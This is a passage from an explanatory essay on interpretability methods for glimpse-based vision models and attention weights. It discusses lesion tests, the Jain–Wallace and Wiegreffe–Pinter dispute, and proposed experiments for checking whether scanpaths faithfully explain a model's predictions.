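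"Sequential strategy" may be a similar label for EVA's sensitivity to order, which could come from a disturbed gate instead.

Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. For a glimpse model, the equivalent is a task with a known strategy. For example, each image could have a digit in every corner and a square in the centre whose colour shows which digit is the label. A successful model would have to look at the square first and then at the corner it indicates. The experimenter could check whether the lesions reveal this strategy before using them on photographs.

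Such a task would also show that the four lesions can't measure how a glimpse helps the model by guiding its gaze, because they impose every fixation. Suppose the experimenter replaces the glimpse of the square with grey but replays the remaining fixations as recorded. The gaze still goes to the right corner, so the model may still give the right answer and the square will seem unimportant. If the gaze policy could choose the later fixations itself, it would no longer have the information it needs to find that corner.

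Jethani and colleagues call an input that only determines which other inputs matter a *control flow feature*. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level may mean that doctors should rely on heart imaging to assess the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. They proved that systems like L2X can leave such features out of their explanations, because the selector can use the troponin level to choose what to reveal without revealing the level itself. In RAM or EVA, by contrast, the policy must glimpse the square before using it, so that glimpse appears in the scanpath.

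### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers who study language models had a similar argument about soft attention. In the text classifiers concerned, a recurrent network turns each word into a vector $h_t$ and gives it a weight $\alpha_t$. The classifier then uses the weighted average

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Many papers presented the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in two ways. They first compared the weights with the effect of small changes to each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On film reviews, the average correlation was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately.

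Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but a very different set that emphasised "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly permuting the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations.

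Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that finding other attention weights with the same result does not make the original explanation false, since it may be one of several. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives.

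Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On one set of news articles, a model that weighted every word equally had an F1 score of 0.960 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.964 for a model with learned weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained new models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. This often worked, which supports Jain and Wallace. But a simpler classifier that processed words one at a time usually did poorly with the new weights. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights therefore held useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether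 one wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to people, or a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of inputs but is not a fail-safe guide. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that attention weights are interpretable only when they are essential to the prediction and do more than act as a gate.

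Hard attention avoids one of these problems. In a recurrent text model, each word's vector also contains information about neighbouring words, so a word with almost no attention weight can still affect the answer through another word's vector. In RAM, MRAM and EVA, a pixel outside every glimpse cannot affect the answer in this way.

Several scanpaths can lead to the same answer, so one scanpath is rarely the only possible explanation. Another problem is that the memory blends the glimpses, much as a recurrent network blends words. A fixed scan is the counterpart of the test with equal attention weights. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that a fixed scan came within one percentage point of the accuracy of learned gaze, so the learned choice of location explains little of that model's accuracy.

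The objection about detached weights also applies to lesions, since no trained policy chose the imposed gaze. An unchanged answer is good evidence that the model did not need its original scanpath for that image, but a change is harder to interpret because it may result from distribution shift.

### From an average loss to one decision

EVA's average loss of 9.3 points under random gaze says little about any particular picture. Let $r_i(G)$ be the share of repeated runs on image $i$ that give the right answer under gaze rule $G$. Over $n$ images, the expected loss is

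$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_i(\text{own}) - r_i(\text{random})\big]$$

Every image could lose 9.3 points, or a tenth of them could lose 93 points and the rest nothing.

Repeated runs would separate these cases. Pan and colleagues measured EVA's running time at 3.06 milliseconds per image, so 100 runs with each kind of gaze on all 10,000 test images would take about 1.7 hours. The standard error of the difference for one image would then be at most about 7 points, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be chance. Up to about 500 of the 10,000 images could still exceed that threshold by chance, so the experimenter should repeat the test on any image that seems important.

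To find out which glimpse mattered, the experimenter could swap the pixels of one glimpse and keep the other eleven. This can fail when glimpses overlap. If two of them show a car's wheels, the answer may change only when both are swapped. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* warns that even an exhaustive series of single lesions can mislead when the parts of a system depend on each other. Testing every combination of kept and swapped glimpses would mean 4,096 runs per image, which EVA could process in about 13 seconds.

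A large loss from a full lesion doesn't mean that every step mattered. In *Visual Scaffolding*, replacing every block of the reasoning almost eliminated correct answers, but replacing a single block in the middle changed the model's next token, roughly its next word, in only 24 of 84 examples on one task and 29 of 96 on the other. The two results measure different things, since a change may affect the final answer without affecting the next word.

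*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) requires that a faithful model's next reasoning and action after each crop fit what the crop contains. Comparing crops that include the target with crops that miss it tests whether the model responds to the difference.

EVA's random sampling makes another test possible. For the picture that EVA correctly labelled "airplane" in one run and mislabelled "dog" in another, the experimenter could build mixed scanpaths that begin with fixations from the successful run and end with fixations from the failed one. Each new scanpath would take one more fixation from the successful run. If the answer changed from "dog" to "airplane" when the seventh fixation was added, that glimpse would have corrected the answer, given the other glimpses in the scanpath.

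The same approach can test explanations of mistakes. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, EVA's prediction for a picture of a car switches between "ship" and "automobile" before ending on "truck". They suggest that the glimpses contained enough evidence to identify a road vehicle but too little to tell a car from a truck. If so, adding a glimpse of the missing detail should correct the prediction. If the prediction were still "truck", the classifier would more likely be at fault. Pan and colleagues propose a similar test, in which human fixations replace part of EVA's scanpath, but leave it for future work.

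### Can a person read the reason?

Even a complete set of these tests would not show that people can understand a model's decision from its scanpath. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* calls the fixations of its model, AdaptiveNN, "a critical window into interpreting the decision-making processes". In the paper's main medical example, the model learned to detect pneumonia from labels alone, and its fixations located lung lesions in agreement with clinicians. This is good evidence that the policy finds medically relevant places, but it doesn't establish that the lesions caused the diagnosis, especially since AdaptiveNN also begins with a quick look at the whole image. Replacing the lesion with healthy tissue while keeping the fixations the same could test that.

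Expert judgement can still expose a bad explanation. Jethani and colleagues showed two radiologists the regions that four systems selected on 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists ranked the systems by whether these regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X had 3.57. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate on this task, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% with the same regions, close to guessing between two diagnoses. The radiologists were therefore right to rank L2X low, although experts could also approve of regions that the model barely used.

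In a better test, participants would study a picture, its scanpath and the model's answer, then predict whether swapping a particular glimpse would change the answer. A second group would make the same predictions from the picture and the answer alone. If both groups did equally well, the scanpath would not have helped the first group predict what the model would do.
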